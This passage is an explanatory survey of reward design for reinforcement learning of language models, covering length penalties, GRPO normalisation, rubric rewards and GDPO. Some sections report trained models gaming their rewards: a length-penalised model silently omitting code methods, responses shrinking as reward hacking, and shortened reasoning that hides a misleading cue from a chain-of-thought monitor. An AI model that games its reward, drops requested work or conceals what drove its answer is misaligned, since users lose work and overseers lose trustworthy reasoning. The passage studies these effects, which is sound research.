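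*Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) uses a more gradual penalty, which grows with both how far a response exceeds a token budget and the share of attempts that solve the problem. Training alternates between phases with and without the penalty.

### Adjusting the strength automatically

A fixed penalty can be too weak early in training and too strong later. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *LEASH*, adjust its strength, λ, after every step:

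reward = correctness − λ × max(0, L / target − 1)

new λ = λ + step size × (average L / target − 1)

A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1 before the length penalty, and the software keeps the reward between −1 and 1 and λ between 0 and 1. Suppose the target is 4,000 tokens, λ is 0.1 and the step size is 0.005. A correct answer of 8,000 tokens earns 0.9. If rollouts also average 8,000 tokens, λ rises to 0.105 for the next step. If the average later drops to 3,000, λ falls by 0.00125 per step.

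The reward cannot go below −1, so a long wrong answer scores no lower than a short one, and in practice the penalty affects only right answers. The rule for λ uses the average length but not accuracy, so it pushes the average towards the target even if accuracy is falling.

Li, Ma and colleagues compared adjustable and fixed penalties on four competition mathematics tests. They also retested the released L1 and ThinkPrune models:

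| Model and training | Accuracy (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 33.1 | 15,727 |
| L1, maximum version | 32.0 | 2,893 |
| ThinkPrune | 31.4 | 5,369 |
| Fixed penalty, 4,000-token target | 31.5 | 6,635 |
| LEASH, 4,000-token target | 33.9 | 5,873 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 75.5 | 19,553 |
| Fixed penalty, 12,000-token target | 73.5 | 15,953 |
| LEASH, 12,000-token target | 74.6 | 14,428 |
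| Fixed penalty, 8,000-token target | 69.9 | 12,072 |
| LEASH, 8,000-token target | 70.1 | 12,042 |

LEASH cut the smaller model's token use by 62.7% and raised its accuracy by 0.8 points. The larger model lost about 1 point of accuracy with a target of 12,000 tokens and 5.5 points with a target of 8,000. At the lower target, adjusting the penalty made almost no difference, so the choice of target mattered far more than the method of reaching it. Losses were smaller outside mathematics. On two tests of science and general knowledge, the model with the 8,000-token target lost 0.6 points and used 29.8% fewer tokens.

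### Choosing a fair comparison

ThinkPrune and LEASH both made the same 1.5-billion-parameter model slightly more accurate while cutting its token use by more than 60%. The model, a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek, had learned to reason only by imitation, so almost any reinforcement learning was likely to improve it. DeepScaleR, the same model after reinforcement learning on mathematics, scored 65.7 in Hou and colleagues' tests, compared with the original's 56.8, and used 43% fewer tokens.

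The difference in accuracy between a model trained with a length penalty and its starting point combines the gain from extra training with any loss from the penalty. DeepScaleR, QwQ and MiMo had already been through reinforcement learning, and all three lost accuracy when trained to give shorter answers. It is better to compare the penalized model with one given the same training without the penalty, as Yuan and colleagues and *Learning to Learn from Context* did.

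The comparison also matters for L1. In LEASH's table, L1 is only 1.1 points below the DeepSeek-distilled model, but Aggarwal and Welleck started from DeepScaleR. On the 2024 AIME, Hou and colleagues recorded 40.3% for DeepScaleR at 9,463 tokens, while Li, Ma and colleagues recorded 28.3% for L1 at 3,140. The two groups used similar test settings, so L1 probably lost about 12 points on this test while using two-thirds fewer tokens. Aggarwal and Welleck could not see this loss in their own comparison because they had also trained their comparison model with a limit of 4,000 tokens.

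### Accuracy peaks at an intermediate length

In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, an ICML paper, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) found that longer reasoning often stops helping, so a length penalty may not reduce accuracy. They trained three small models many times, changing the type and strength of the length control but keeping the rest of the training the same. They then compared the accuracy of the finished models with the average length of their answers.

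One of the methods, ALP, penalises length more on problems that the model usually solves:

reward = correct − β × L × max(share of rollouts that are right, 1/G)

G is the group size, and β sets the strength of the length penalty, with 0 meaning no penalty. On the 2024 AIME, the best ALP version of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per answer. The version without a penalty scored 19.5% with more than 12,000 tokens.

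Many of the other comparisons, including programming tests, showed the same peak followed by a plateau or decline. A DeepSeek-distilled Qwen model showed it on all four mathematics tests and with three length-control methods. A Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters was a partial exception, because its version without a penalty matched or slightly beat the best penalised one.

Nohara and colleagues explain the pattern by separating a model's most common answer from its individual answers. Suppose two models, one trained to write shorter answers than the other, each answer two problems ten times:

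| Result | Shorter answers | Longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 9 right | 6 right, 4 different wrong answers |
| Problem B | 2 right, 5 with the same wrong answer | 4 right, 6 different wrong answers |
| Share of all answers that are right | 55% | 50% |
| Problems whose most common answer is right | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

The model with longer answers has a most common answer that is correct more often, but its individual answers vary more. Nohara and colleagues found this at long lengths in all three models. A developer who samples many answers and takes the most common one may therefore prefer longer reasoning than a developer who needs a single answer, though sampling many answers multiplies the compute required.

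These results do not identify a best length for other models. The largest model had 4 billion parameters, training cut rollouts off at 16,000 tokens, and training for a different number of steps might move the peak. The AIME gap is also less than two questions, and the ALP score is the highest among several versions. Nohara and colleagues note that the best penalty strength varies by method and model, so developers still have to search for it.

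In a similar search, *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) found that a penalty strength of 1.0 made answers much shorter but limited the gains from training. As the penalty weakened, performance improved and then levelled off. The paper settled on 0.33, near the start of the plateau, which kept most of the gains and still shortened answers substantially.

### DeepSeek-V3.2 and Speciale

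DeepSeek offers a comparison at a much larger scale. *DeepSeek-V3.2* also describes an experimental variant, Speciale, trained with a weaker length penalty. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the number of output tokens in brackets:

| Test | V3.2 | Speciale |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 93.1 (16,000) | 96.0 (23,000) |
| HMMT February 2025 (student mathematics competition) | 92.5 (19,000) | 99.2 (27,000) |
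| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 83.3 (16,000) | 88.7 (27,000) |
| GPQA Diamond | 82.4 (7,000) | 85.7 (16,000) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, text only) | 25.1 (21,000) | 30.6 (35,000) |

Speciale scored higher on every test and used 42% to 129% more tokens. It led by less than one question out of 30 on the AIME, and by 5.5 points on Humanity's Last Exam, where it used two-thirds more tokens.

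The difference cannot be attributed entirely to the weaker penalty, because DeepSeek also changed other parts of the training. It trained Speciale only on reasoning data, while V3.2 also trained on general conversation and agent tasks. Speciale also received extra training on mathematical proofs, with a separate dataset and reward method. The size of the change to the penalty is unclear, because DeepSeek does not give the formula and describes the penalty as reduced in one place but refers to removing the length restriction in another.

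In DeepSeek's own comparison, Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 37.7% on Humanity's Last Exam with about 15,000 tokens, a higher score with fewer tokens than either of these late-2025 DeepSeek models. DeepSeek acknowledges that Speciale is much less token-efficient than Gemini, and it kept the stricter length limits in the official V3.2 to reduce cost and waiting time.

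## Unintended effects of length terms, explicit and hidden

A length penalty rewards a model for leaving text out, and the correctness reward discourages this only when the text is needed to solve the training problems. In mathematics, much of the omitted text is repetition, but on other tasks the model can also leave out work that the user asked for. Even when the reward contains no length term, training can favour shorter or longer answers because of how the software computes the update or because another reward component correlates with length.

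### Shortcuts outside mathematics

In early 2026, two researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on about 2,400 mathematics problems and then tested it for side effects outside mathematics. They used Arora and Zanette's length penalty, which applies only to correct answers. With a penalty strength of 0.4, accuracy on the 2025 AIME held up over 100 training steps, so a developer who tested only mathematics would have seen no harm.

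One of their tests used a text of 2,500 tokens with a single misspelling, "independant", and asked how many spelling errors it contained. Before training, the model recited and checked every word, and answered correctly in 94 of 100 attempts. After training, it answered correctly in 84 of 100. In about 8 of the 16 wrong answers, it had gone through the text paragraph by paragraph and found no errors.

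The model chose the quicker method at the start of its reasoning, so the penalty seems to have affected its plan as well as its wording. When the researchers told it to think step by step, it went back to checking every word. The drop in accuracy is about 2.3 times its standard error and comes from one text. The comparison was with the untrained model, so training on mathematics in general could have caused some of the drop.

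Another test involved refactoring, or reorganising code without changing what it does. Each task gave the model a class, a bundle of related functions called methods. The model had to turn one method into a standalone function, update any other methods that used it, and return the complete code. The researchers used their most compressed model, which they had trained for another 60 steps at a strength of 0.6. Its accuracy dropped sharply on two tasks. It wrote the standalone function correctly and began copying out the class, but often stopped just before the place where the extracted method had been, omitting the methods that came after it.

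None of the missing methods needed changes. When the researchers reordered the code so that a later method did need an update, performance recovered fully. The model had apparently skipped only text it could have copied word for word, which the researchers describe as a mild kind of laziness that still completes the essence of the task. Skipping such text is reasonable if a person reads the reply, but software that replaced the old file with the model's output would delete working code. A judge model that read the chain of thought could not detect the omission.

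The researchers also tested three models on 2,500 requests involving fraud and deception. Compared with the same training without a penalty, training with one made short, flat refusals more common in all three models, by roughly 3 to 8 percentage points, and refusals with an explanation less common. The models complied with almost the same share of requests, so the penalty mostly affected how they refused. On 100 ordinary user requests, a judge model found little difference in invented facts, confusion, tone or the amount of information, although a sample this small could miss small changes.

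### Whether shortened reasoning states what drove the answer

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer. One common test adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model then switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought would mention the hint.

In a later version of their paper, Arora and Zanette reported that a length penalty made models less faithful on this test. The 2026 researchers found the opposite. Much of the disagreement comes from what each group counted as faithful. Arora and Zanette searched the reasoning for words such as "Stanford" and "professor", so any mention of the hint was enough. The 2026 researchers used a judge model and required the reasoning to state that the answer depended on the hint. A model that wrote "the professor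 says C, but I should work this out myself" and then chose C would count as faithful only by Arora and Zanette's method.

These invented figures for 100 switched answers show how the two measures can move in opposite directions:

| Chain of thought | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| States that the answer depends on the hint | 40 | 50 |
| Mentions the hint but does not rely on it | 30 | 5 |
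| Does not mention the hint | 30 | 45 |
| **Faithful if any mention counts** | 70 | 55 |
| **Faithful if the model must state reliance** | 40 | 50 |

The 2026 researchers tested this explanation on the models that Arora and Zanette had trained. When they counted mentions, their results matched the earlier ones within the margin of error for all but one model. When they required stated reliance, faithfulness rose with the strength of the penalty.

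A reviewer can at least learn from a bare mention that the hint was there and might have mattered. A statement that the model relied on the hint is better evidence that the reasoning explains the answer, but counting only such statements misses the loss of bare mentions.

Faithfulness also differed considerably depending on whether the hint came at the start, middle or end of the prompt, and the researchers had to try several positions to reproduce the earlier results. They mostly placed the hint in the middle, where it changed the most answers.

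In their tests, faithfulness rose roughly in proportion to how much the penalty had shortened the model's mathematics answers. One possible reason is that short answers were already more faithful and the penalty made them more common. The researchers estimated that this could explain at most about 41% of the increase for the most heavily penalised model. Even among answers of equal length, those from the penalised models mentioned relying on the hint more often, and the researchers found no convincing explanation. When asked afterwards, the penalised models were also more likely to answer that they had used the hint, even when the chain of thought in question came from the untrained model.

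Neither study is conclusive. Both count only answers that switched to the hint, and training can change which answers switch. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and a planted hint in a multiple-choice question is an unusually simple influence.

### Predicting answers and detecting influence

In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested two uses of a chain of thought separately. They trained three models on 2,223 competition mathematics problems, using three designs from the previous section: ThinkPrune's hard limit, L1's target length and Kimi's comparison within a group.

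Their faithfulness test measures how well the reasoning helps an observer predict the model's other answers. A second language model sees, for example, a patient's details and the first model's diagnosis. It then predicts the first model's diagnosis for a similar patient, both with and without seeing the original chain of thought. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the reasoning provides:

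score = (accuracy with reasoning − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For the untrained Olmo model, predictions were right 64.2% of the time without the reasoning and 77.9% with it. The score is therefore 13.7 / 35.8, or about 38%.

The score fell significantly in 11 of 15 combinations of model and method. The table shows five of them. Consistency is how often a model gives its own most common answer when asked the same question ten times:

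| Model and method | Reduction in length | Score (%), before → after | Consistency (%), before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo, 7 billion parameters, L1 with a 1,000-token target | about 70% | 38.4 → 21.3 | 91.9 → 84.4 |
| Olmo, 7 billion, ThinkPrune | 29% | 38.4 → 38.5 | 91.9 → 91.5 |
| Qwen, 4 billion, Kimi's penalty | 75% | 32.7 → 23.0 | 89.1 → 84.9 |
| Qwen, 8 billion, Kimi's penalty | 65% | 29.8 → 33.1 | 90.9 → 90.9 |
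| Qwen, 8 billion, ThinkPrune | 42% | 29.8 → 29.6 | 90.9 → 91.3 |

Changes in the faithfulness score correlated much more strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) than with changes in length (0.46). If a model answers the same question differently each time, no explanation can make it predictable. On a set of diabetes questions, the untrained Olmo model almost always based its answer on the patient's glucose level and named glucose as the deciding factor. After training with L1, it still named glucose, but its answers no longer reliably followed the glucose level. Its consistency fell from 99.4% to 83.5% and its faithfulness score from 76.7% to 11.8%.

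Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tested monitorability, meaning here whether another model can tell from the chain of thought that something in the prompt influenced the answer. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects both how well the other model detects real influence and how well it avoids false alarms. When the influence was a user's political views or other preferences, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its score before training, even with reasoning up to 70% shorter.

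The results were worse for medical questions with a misleading cue, such as a claim that most colleagues favour a particular wrong answer. Most trained models lost 0.1 or less, but all three lost more than 0.2 when told to use only 512 tokens. When the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model followed the cue, the monitor misclassified 40% of its responses as ignoring it, up from 6% before training. The loss depended more on how far training had shortened the reasoning than on its final length. Some models also became more easily swayed by the medical cues, a separate problem from whether their reasoning reveals the influence.

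These comparisons use the models before training as the baseline, so they do not separate the effect of the length term from the effect of reinforcement learning on mathematics. They also exclude long agent tasks, which were too difficult for the models that Lewis-Lim and colleagues could train.

Other evidence is mixed. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite one study in which a word-count penalty had no consistent effect on monitorability, and another in which a penalty for exceeding a fixed length reduced monitorability on toy tasks. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that monitorability improves as models reason longer. But that result concerns how much a model reasons, and training a model to reason less could have other effects.

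### Dividing the loss by length

The loss is the quantity that training software tries to reduce, and it can contain a length preference that appears nowhere in the reward. In the original form of GRPO, the software averages the loss over the tokens of each rollout before averaging over the group. Leaving aside the cap on updates and the penalty for drift, the update for a group of G rollouts is

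update = (1/G) × sum of (Aᵢ / Lᵢ) × gᵢ

Aᵢ is the advantage of rollout i, Lᵢ is its length, and gᵢ is the change in the parameters that would make the whole rollout more likely. The division therefore has the same effect as replacing each advantage with Aᵢ / Lᵢ. Suppose a group has two right and two wrong answers:

| Rollout | Advantage | Advantage per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 1,000 tokens | +1 | +1.00 |
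| Right, 4,000 tokens | +1 | +0.25 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −1 | −1.00 |
| Wrong, 4,000 tokens | −1 | −0.25 |

The update discourages the long wrong answer only a quarter as strongly as the short one, and it reinforces the short right answer four times as strongly as the long one. Over many steps, the model's right answers should become shorter and its wrong ones longer. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) described this bias and introduced a corrected algorithm, Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division by length.

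The formula alone does not determine whether the average answer gets longer or shorter. In the table, the effects of the two short answers cancel out, as do those of the two long ones. The average length changes only if length and correctness are related, as they usually are.

Arora and Zanette ran into this bias in the training runs they used for comparison, which had no length penalty. Their algorithm was not GRPO, but their training library also divided the loss by length. These are average tokens per answer before and after 100 steps:

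| Test | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 676 → 1,283 | 1,626 → 1,346 |
| MATH500 | 5,310 → 3,469 | 4,044 → 3,340 |
| AIME 2024 | 16,067 → 13,097 | 13,173 → 11,725 |

Answers became shorter in five of the six cases. Arora and Zanette first suspected that this happened because the models had never been through reinforcement learning, or because the training problems were too easy. They later traced the reduction to the division by length. When they removed the division, training no longer changed answer length.

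### Restarting interrupted rollouts

A long rollout can take hours, and the computer running it may fail or have to switch to other work. The DeepSeek-V4 report (DeepSeek, 2026) describes a rollout service designed to cope with such interruptions. Discarding an unfinished rollout and sampling a new one favours short rollouts, because they are more likely to finish before an interruption.

Suppose a model writes rollouts of 2,000 and 20,000 tokens equally often, and each 1,000 tokens carries a 5% risk of interruption. A short rollout finishes without interruption about 90% of the time, and a long one about 36%. If the software restarts every interrupted rollout from scratch, long rollouts make up 28% of the finished data instead of 50%.

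The loss matters most on questions that require long reasoning. If half of the long rollouts are right and all the short ones are wrong, the share of right answers falls from 25% to 14%. The share of eight-rollout groups with no right answer rises from 10% to 29%, and those groups provide no training signal about correctness. The problem is hard to notice because every finished rollout is a real output with the correct reward.

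Saving the tokens already written and continuing from them avoids the bias. Regenerating the same text would also avoid it, if the software reused the same random choices and reproduced its calculations exactly, but the developer would have to generate the lost tokens twice. Dropping the slowest rollouts to keep training on schedule creates a similar bias towards short ones.

### Rubric scores that favour long answers

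Other reward components can act as length terms. A grounding reward can shorten answers, while a rubric usually lengthens them because each extra paragraph is another chance to meet a criterion.

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters to write research plans. Each research goal came with ten criteria extracted from a published paper, such as requiring the proposed method to work without human intervention. A frozen copy of the original model graded the plans. It counted a criterion as met only if the relevant part of the plan also followed seven general guidelines, including being specific and having no overlooked flaws. The main part of the reward was the share of criteria met.

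In early experiments, the plans became much longer. Goel and colleagues give two reasons: longer plans are likely to address more criteria, and judge models tend to prefer longer text regardless of its content. The first effect can be large even if the writing doesn't improve. If each page of a plan has an independent 30% chance of meeting any given criterion, a one-page plan meets three of the ten on average and a three-page plan meets 6.6.

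Goel and colleagues responded by setting a strict length limit on the final plan and penalizing plans that exceeded it, but they let the model reason beforehand for as long as it needed. Because space in the plan is limited, the model has to prioritize the criteria that matter most. Limiting the reasoning but not the plan would have left the incentive for padding in place.

Machine-learning experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of research goals. That comparison covers the whole training method, so it does not show how much the length limit contributed. The limit also addresses only one way a judge can reward the wrong things. In the medical experiment described earlier, shortening the answers did not restore their quality.

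### Drift towards short answers

In *Beyond Monolithic Rewards*, Gulhane and Indurthi (2025) saw the opposite change in models that read images. They trained Qwen models at Zoom on about 21,000 questions, many of them mathematical. A program scored the answers it could check, and a learned reward model or a measure of similarity to a reference answer scored the rest.

Without a length term, the accuracy reward rose during training while the responses became steadily shorter. Many were incomplete, and the shortening often made them less correct. Gulhane and Indurthi regard this as reward hacking. The division by length described above could also shorten responses, so the reward may not be the only cause.

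Their remedy penalises wrong answers for being short:

penalty = −clip(L_min − L, 0, P)

L is the length of the wrong answer, L_min is the length of the shortest correct answer in the group, and P is the largest allowed penalty. Suppose the correct answers have 120 and 200 tokens. A wrong answer of 40 tokens is 80 tokens shorter than the shortest correct answer, so its penalty is 80 or P, whichever is smaller. A wrong answer of 150 tokens gets no penalty, and neither does a correct answer of any length.

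This stopped the decline in length. The shortest correct answer sets the threshold, so the penalty adapts to each question and does not push the model to write more than a correct answer needs. But a group without a correct answer has no threshold, so the penalty does not apply to the questions where the model is most likely to give up. A model can also avoid the penalty by padding a wrong answer, since the formula measures only length.

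## Combining components into one score

A developer with several reward components has to combine them into one advantage per rollout. Most developers use a weighted sum. Some add gates, and others convert each component into its own advantage before adding. Every method sets a trade-off between qualities, such as how much accuracy a model can lose for a shorter answer and still score higher. The published weights often don't reflect this trade-off accurately.

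### Three published rewards

The reward in *Magistral* starts with a format check. An answer with missing or repeated reasoning tags, or without a boxed result or a code block, scores 0 and gets no further grading. A well-formatted answer earns 0.1, plus 0.9 if it is correct. It then gains 0.1 for keeping to one language and loses up to 0.1 as it nears the maximum length.

R3S, by Liu, Wang and colleagues, gives a response a reward of 0 unless its format is right, its reasoning and answer are both in the target language, and its text does not repeat itself. A response that meets all three conditions earns 1 if its answer is right and 0.1 if it is wrong.

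In *FEVO*, Pang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model at Baidu to answer financial questions. Their reward is −2 for a broken format, −1.5 for a well-formatted wrong answer and 2 for a well-formatted right one. The reward drops by another 0.5 if neither Chinese nor English makes up at least 80% of the model's tokens.

| Answer, well below the maximum length | Magistral | R3S | FEVO |
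|---|---|---|---|
| Right, good format, one language | 1.1 | 1 | 2 |
| Right, good format, mixed languages | 1.0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Wrong, good format, one language | 0.2 | 0.1 | −1.5 |
| Right, broken format, one language | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Magistral and FEVO use very different numbers for nearly the same preferences. Adding 2 to FEVO's values and dividing by 4 gives 1, 0.875, 0.125 and 0, and neither operation would change the result of GRPO's formula. But FEVO used an algorithm with a value model, so that formula does not describe its updates.

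R3S differs in substance because it scores a right answer in mixed languages below a wrong answer in the right language. Its strict repetition rule also rejects any text in which a run of 20 tokens appears twice, so a correct solution that repeats a long equation could score 0. On AIME problems in five languages, 30.7% of a small Qwen model's outputs fell into repetition after training with a correctness reward and a 0.1 language bonus, compared with 9.8% after training with R3S. R3S also trains the model with hints and translations, so the repetition rule may account for only part of the difference.

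### One group through the GRPO formula

For a group with one rollout of each kind in the table, Magistral's values give a mean of 0.575 and a standard deviation of about 0.48. R3S's values give a mean of 0.275 and a standard deviation of about 0.42.

| Answer | Magistral: reward | Magistral: advantage | R3S: reward | R3S: advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, good format, one language | 1.1 | +1.09 | 1 | +1.72 |
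| Right, mixed languages | 1.0 | +0.88 | 0 | −0.65 |
| Wrong, good format, one language | 0.2 | −0.78 | 0.1 | −0.42 |
| Right, broken format | 0 | −1.19 | 0 | −0.65 |

Under Magistral's reward, the update lowers the probability of a right answer with broken tags more than that of a wrong answer with correct tags. This does little damage once nearly every rollout has the tags. It could do more damage early in training, as happened in the experiments with strict format scores described earlier.

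If all four answers are right and well formatted but two of them mix languages, the rewards are 1.1, 1.1, 1.0 and 1.0, the standard deviation is 0.05, and the advantages are +1 and −1. The 0.1 language bonus therefore has the same effect as the whole correctness reward in a group where half the answers are right. As a model learns to answer its training questions, more of its groups look like this one, and the small components gain influence even though their weights stay the same.

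Mistral used a different version of the formula, which subtracts the group's mean but then divides by the standard deviation of the advantages across a minibatch, which contains many groups. If the two groups above made up a minibatch, that standard deviation would be about 0.34. The first group's advantages would be +1.53, +1.24, −1.10 and −1.68, and the second group's would be only +0.15 and −0.15. The language bonus would still have an effect, but only about a tenth as large as the differences in the first group. Mistral also discards groups in which every reward is the same, but the second group would stay because its rewards differ.

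R3S avoids the opposite problem, in which small rewards dominate groups of wrong answers. If every answer to a problem is wrong even after a hint, the software discards the group, so the 0.1 reward for a well-formatted wrong answer can't be the only reward in a group used for training. However, the software checks only whether a group contains a right answer, not whether that answer met the other conditions for a reward. Suppose a group has five well-formatted wrong answers and one right answer written in English to a Thai question. Each wrong answer gets a reward of 0.1 and the right one gets 0, so each wrong answer has an advantage of +0.45 and the right one has −2.24.

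### What a bonus costs in accuracy

Magistral's reward adds 0.1 for keeping to one language and 0.9 for a correct answer, so keeping to one language raises the average reward unless it lowers accuracy by more than 0.1/0.9, or about 11 percentage points. For FEVO, the threshold is 0.5/3.5, or about 14 points. Under R3S, an answer in mixed languages earns nothing, so no loss of accuracy would make mixing languages earn more.

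The same reasoning applies to length. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a short answer earns a bonus of w. Long answers to a question are right with probability p, and short ones with probability q. If the software simply adds the bonus, short answers earn more on average when

q + w > p

If a gate restricts the bonus to right answers, a short answer earns 1 + w when it is right and 0 otherwise. Short answers then earn more when

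q × (1 + w) > p

Take p = 0.5 and w = 1, so the two components have equal weight:

| Accuracy of short answers, q | Short answers, plain sum | Short answers, gated | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Under the plain sum, short answers earn more than long ones even if they are never right. With the gate, they earn more only when q is above 0.25. At q = 0.3, for example, they still earn more despite being right 20 percentage points less often. Gating therefore reduces the incentive to trade correctness for brevity but doesn't remove it.

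The two rules also treat easy and hard questions differently. With a plain sum, a model can lose up to w in accuracy on any question and still gain reward by answering briefly. With a gate, it can lose up to a fraction w/(1 + w) of its accuracy. Suppose w is 0.1. The rules nearly agree on an easy question where long answers are right 90% of the time. Short answers earn more on average if they are right over 80% of the time under the plain sum, or over 82% under the gate. On a hard question where long answers are right 8% of the time, the plain sum gives an instant wrong answer a reward of 0.1, while a long answer averages 0.08. Under the gate, a wrong answer earns nothing, so the model can't increase its reward by giving up.

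### Normalising each component separately

GRPO adds the components first and then normalises the total. Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA argued in January 2026 that this loses information. In their simplest example, a group has two rollouts and two rewards, each 0 or 1. If the rollouts total 0 and 1, the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If they total 0 and 2, the advantages are exactly the same, although the better rollout now meets both goals instead of one. (These figures use the sample standard deviation. The population version used elsewhere here gives −1 and +1, with the same problem.)

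Their alternative is Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), which has three steps:

1. Within each group, compute a separate advantage for every component, using the usual formula.
2. Multiply each of these advantages by the component's weight and add them up.
3. Subtract the mean of the results across the whole batch and divide by their standard deviation.

Before the last step, totals of 0 and 1 still give advantages of −0.71 and +0.71, but totals of 0 and 2 give −1.41 and +1.41. The last step keeps the advantages from growing as developers add components. Without it, some of NVIDIA's training runs failed to converge.

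*BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captions, proves a related point. Under GRPO, two rollouts with the same weighted total always get the same advantage, however different their components are. GDPO can tell them apart. Suppose one answer in a group of eight is right but badly formatted, four are wrong but well formatted, and three are neither:

| Rollouts | Total reward | GRPO advantage | GDPO, before the batch step |
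|---|---|---|---|
| 1 right, badly formatted | 1 | +0.77 | +1.65 |
| 4 wrong, well formatted | 1 | +0.77 | +0.62 |
| 3 wrong, badly formatted | 0 | −1.29 | −1.38 |

In this group, GRPO reinforces the correct answer and the well-formatted wrong answers equally, while GDPO reinforces the correct answer more, but only because correct answers are rarer than well-formatted ones. If good formatting were rarer, GDPO would reinforce the well-formatted answers more.

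GDPO separates rollouts with equal total rewards only when some components vary more than others within the group. One of NVIDIA's examples overstates this benefit. In it, one component gives three rollouts rewards of (1, 1, 0) and the other gives them (0, 0, 1), so every total is 1 and GRPO's advantages are all zero. Liu, Dong and colleagues write that GDPO's advantages would not be zero, but the two components' advantages are exact opposites and cancel when weighted equally.

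GDPO keeps the small bonus from having too much influence. In the group where every answer is right and two mix languages, the language advantages are +1 and −1, and a weight of 0.1 reduces them to +0.1 and −0.1. The batch step then scales them together with the advantages from all the other groups. The developer has to apply the weight in step 2 because step 1 removes the original sizes of the rewards. If both had a weight of 1, a language reward of 0.1 and a correctness reward of 0.9 would have equal influence.

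### Tool calls and the missing format

Liu, Dong and colleagues tested GDPO on ToolRL's task, with its correctness score from −3 to 3 and format score of 0 or 1. They trained two Qwen models for 100 steps with four rollouts per question. The results are averages over five runs:

| Model and training | Tool-calling accuracy (%) | Correct format (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, before training | 17.9 | 4.7 |
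| GRPO | 30.2 | 76.3 |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3 | 0 |
| GDPO | 32.8 | 80.7 |
| 3 billion parameters, before training | 31.9 | 58.4 |
| GRPO | 39.2 | 81.6 |
| GDPO | 40.9 | 82.2 |

GDPO did best on both measures, though its lead on the larger model was small. With GRPO without the standard deviation, the model learned to make correct calls almost as well as with ordinary GRPO but never learned the format. Liu, Dong and colleagues treat this as a sign of unstable training.

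The difference in scale offers a more specific explanation. The correctness score has a range six times as wide as the format score. With the division, format can act at full strength in groups where the calls are equally good, as the language bonus did in the earlier example. Without the division, format is always a small part of the signal. The amplification from the division can give a minor bonus too much influence, but it may also be why this model learned the format. Mistral's scaling across a minibatch also keeps small bonuses small, but Magistral's format check is a gate on correctness, so learning the format doesn't depend on a small bonus.

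### Length wins first

For mathematics, Liu, Dong and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and another 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. They trained three models for 500 steps with 16 rollouts per question. With both algorithms, the models reached an almost perfect length score within about 100 steps, while correctness dipped. This is expected from the exchange rate, because with w = 1 and a length reward that doesn't depend on correctness, a short answer, even a wrong one, always earns at least as much as a long one.

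Correctness then recovered, and it recovered further under GDPO. For the smallest model under GRPO, it started to fall again after about 400 steps, and the longest responses in each batch grew sharply. These are the results on the 2024 AIME:

| Model | Accuracy (%): before | GRPO | GDPO | Over 4,000 tokens (%): before | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 29.8 | 23.1 | 29.4 | 91.5 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
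| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 55.4 | 50.2 | 53.1 | 85.6 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 63.7 | 54.6 | 56.9 | 71.3 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

GDPO beat GRPO on every model, but neither algorithm matched the accuracy that the models had before training. On easier tests, accuracy often rose.

The model does not always learn the easy component first. *SAW* (2026) used GRPO to train a model on ToolRL's rewards, weighted equally. The correctness score levelled off quickly, while the format score was still changing.

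GDPO's very low share of long answers probably comes from step 1. Suppose 8 of 16 answers are right and only one answer, a right one, is over the limit. Because long answers are so rare in the group, the length component gives this one an advantage of −3.87:

| Rollouts | GRPO, plain | GDPO, plain | GRPO, gated | GDPO, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 right, short | +1.13 | +1.26 | +1.10 | +2.13 |
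| 1 right, long | −0.88 | −2.87 | +0.06 | +0.12 |
| 8 wrong, short | −0.88 | −0.74 | −0.97 | −1.88 |

The GDPO figures leave out the batch step, so figures can be compared only within a column. Without a gate, GRPO treats the long right answer the same as a wrong one, and GDPO penalises it almost four times as much as a wrong one. With a gate, both algorithms slightly reinforce the long right answer. The gate therefore matters more when rewards are normalised separately.

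### Changing the weight or adding a gate

Liu, Dong and colleagues then varied the weight of the length reward on the 7-billion-parameter model, with and without a gate that restricts this reward to right answers. The table gives AIME accuracy, with the share of answers over 4,000 tokens in brackets, both in percent:

| Length weight | GRPO, plain | GDPO, plain | GRPO, gated | GDPO, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
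| 1.0 | 50.2 (2.1) | 53.1 (0.2) | 53.3 (29.2) | 57.7 (12.3) |
| 0.75 | 51.2 (2.5) | 54.4 (1.5) | 55.5 (38.3) | 56.0 (31.9) |
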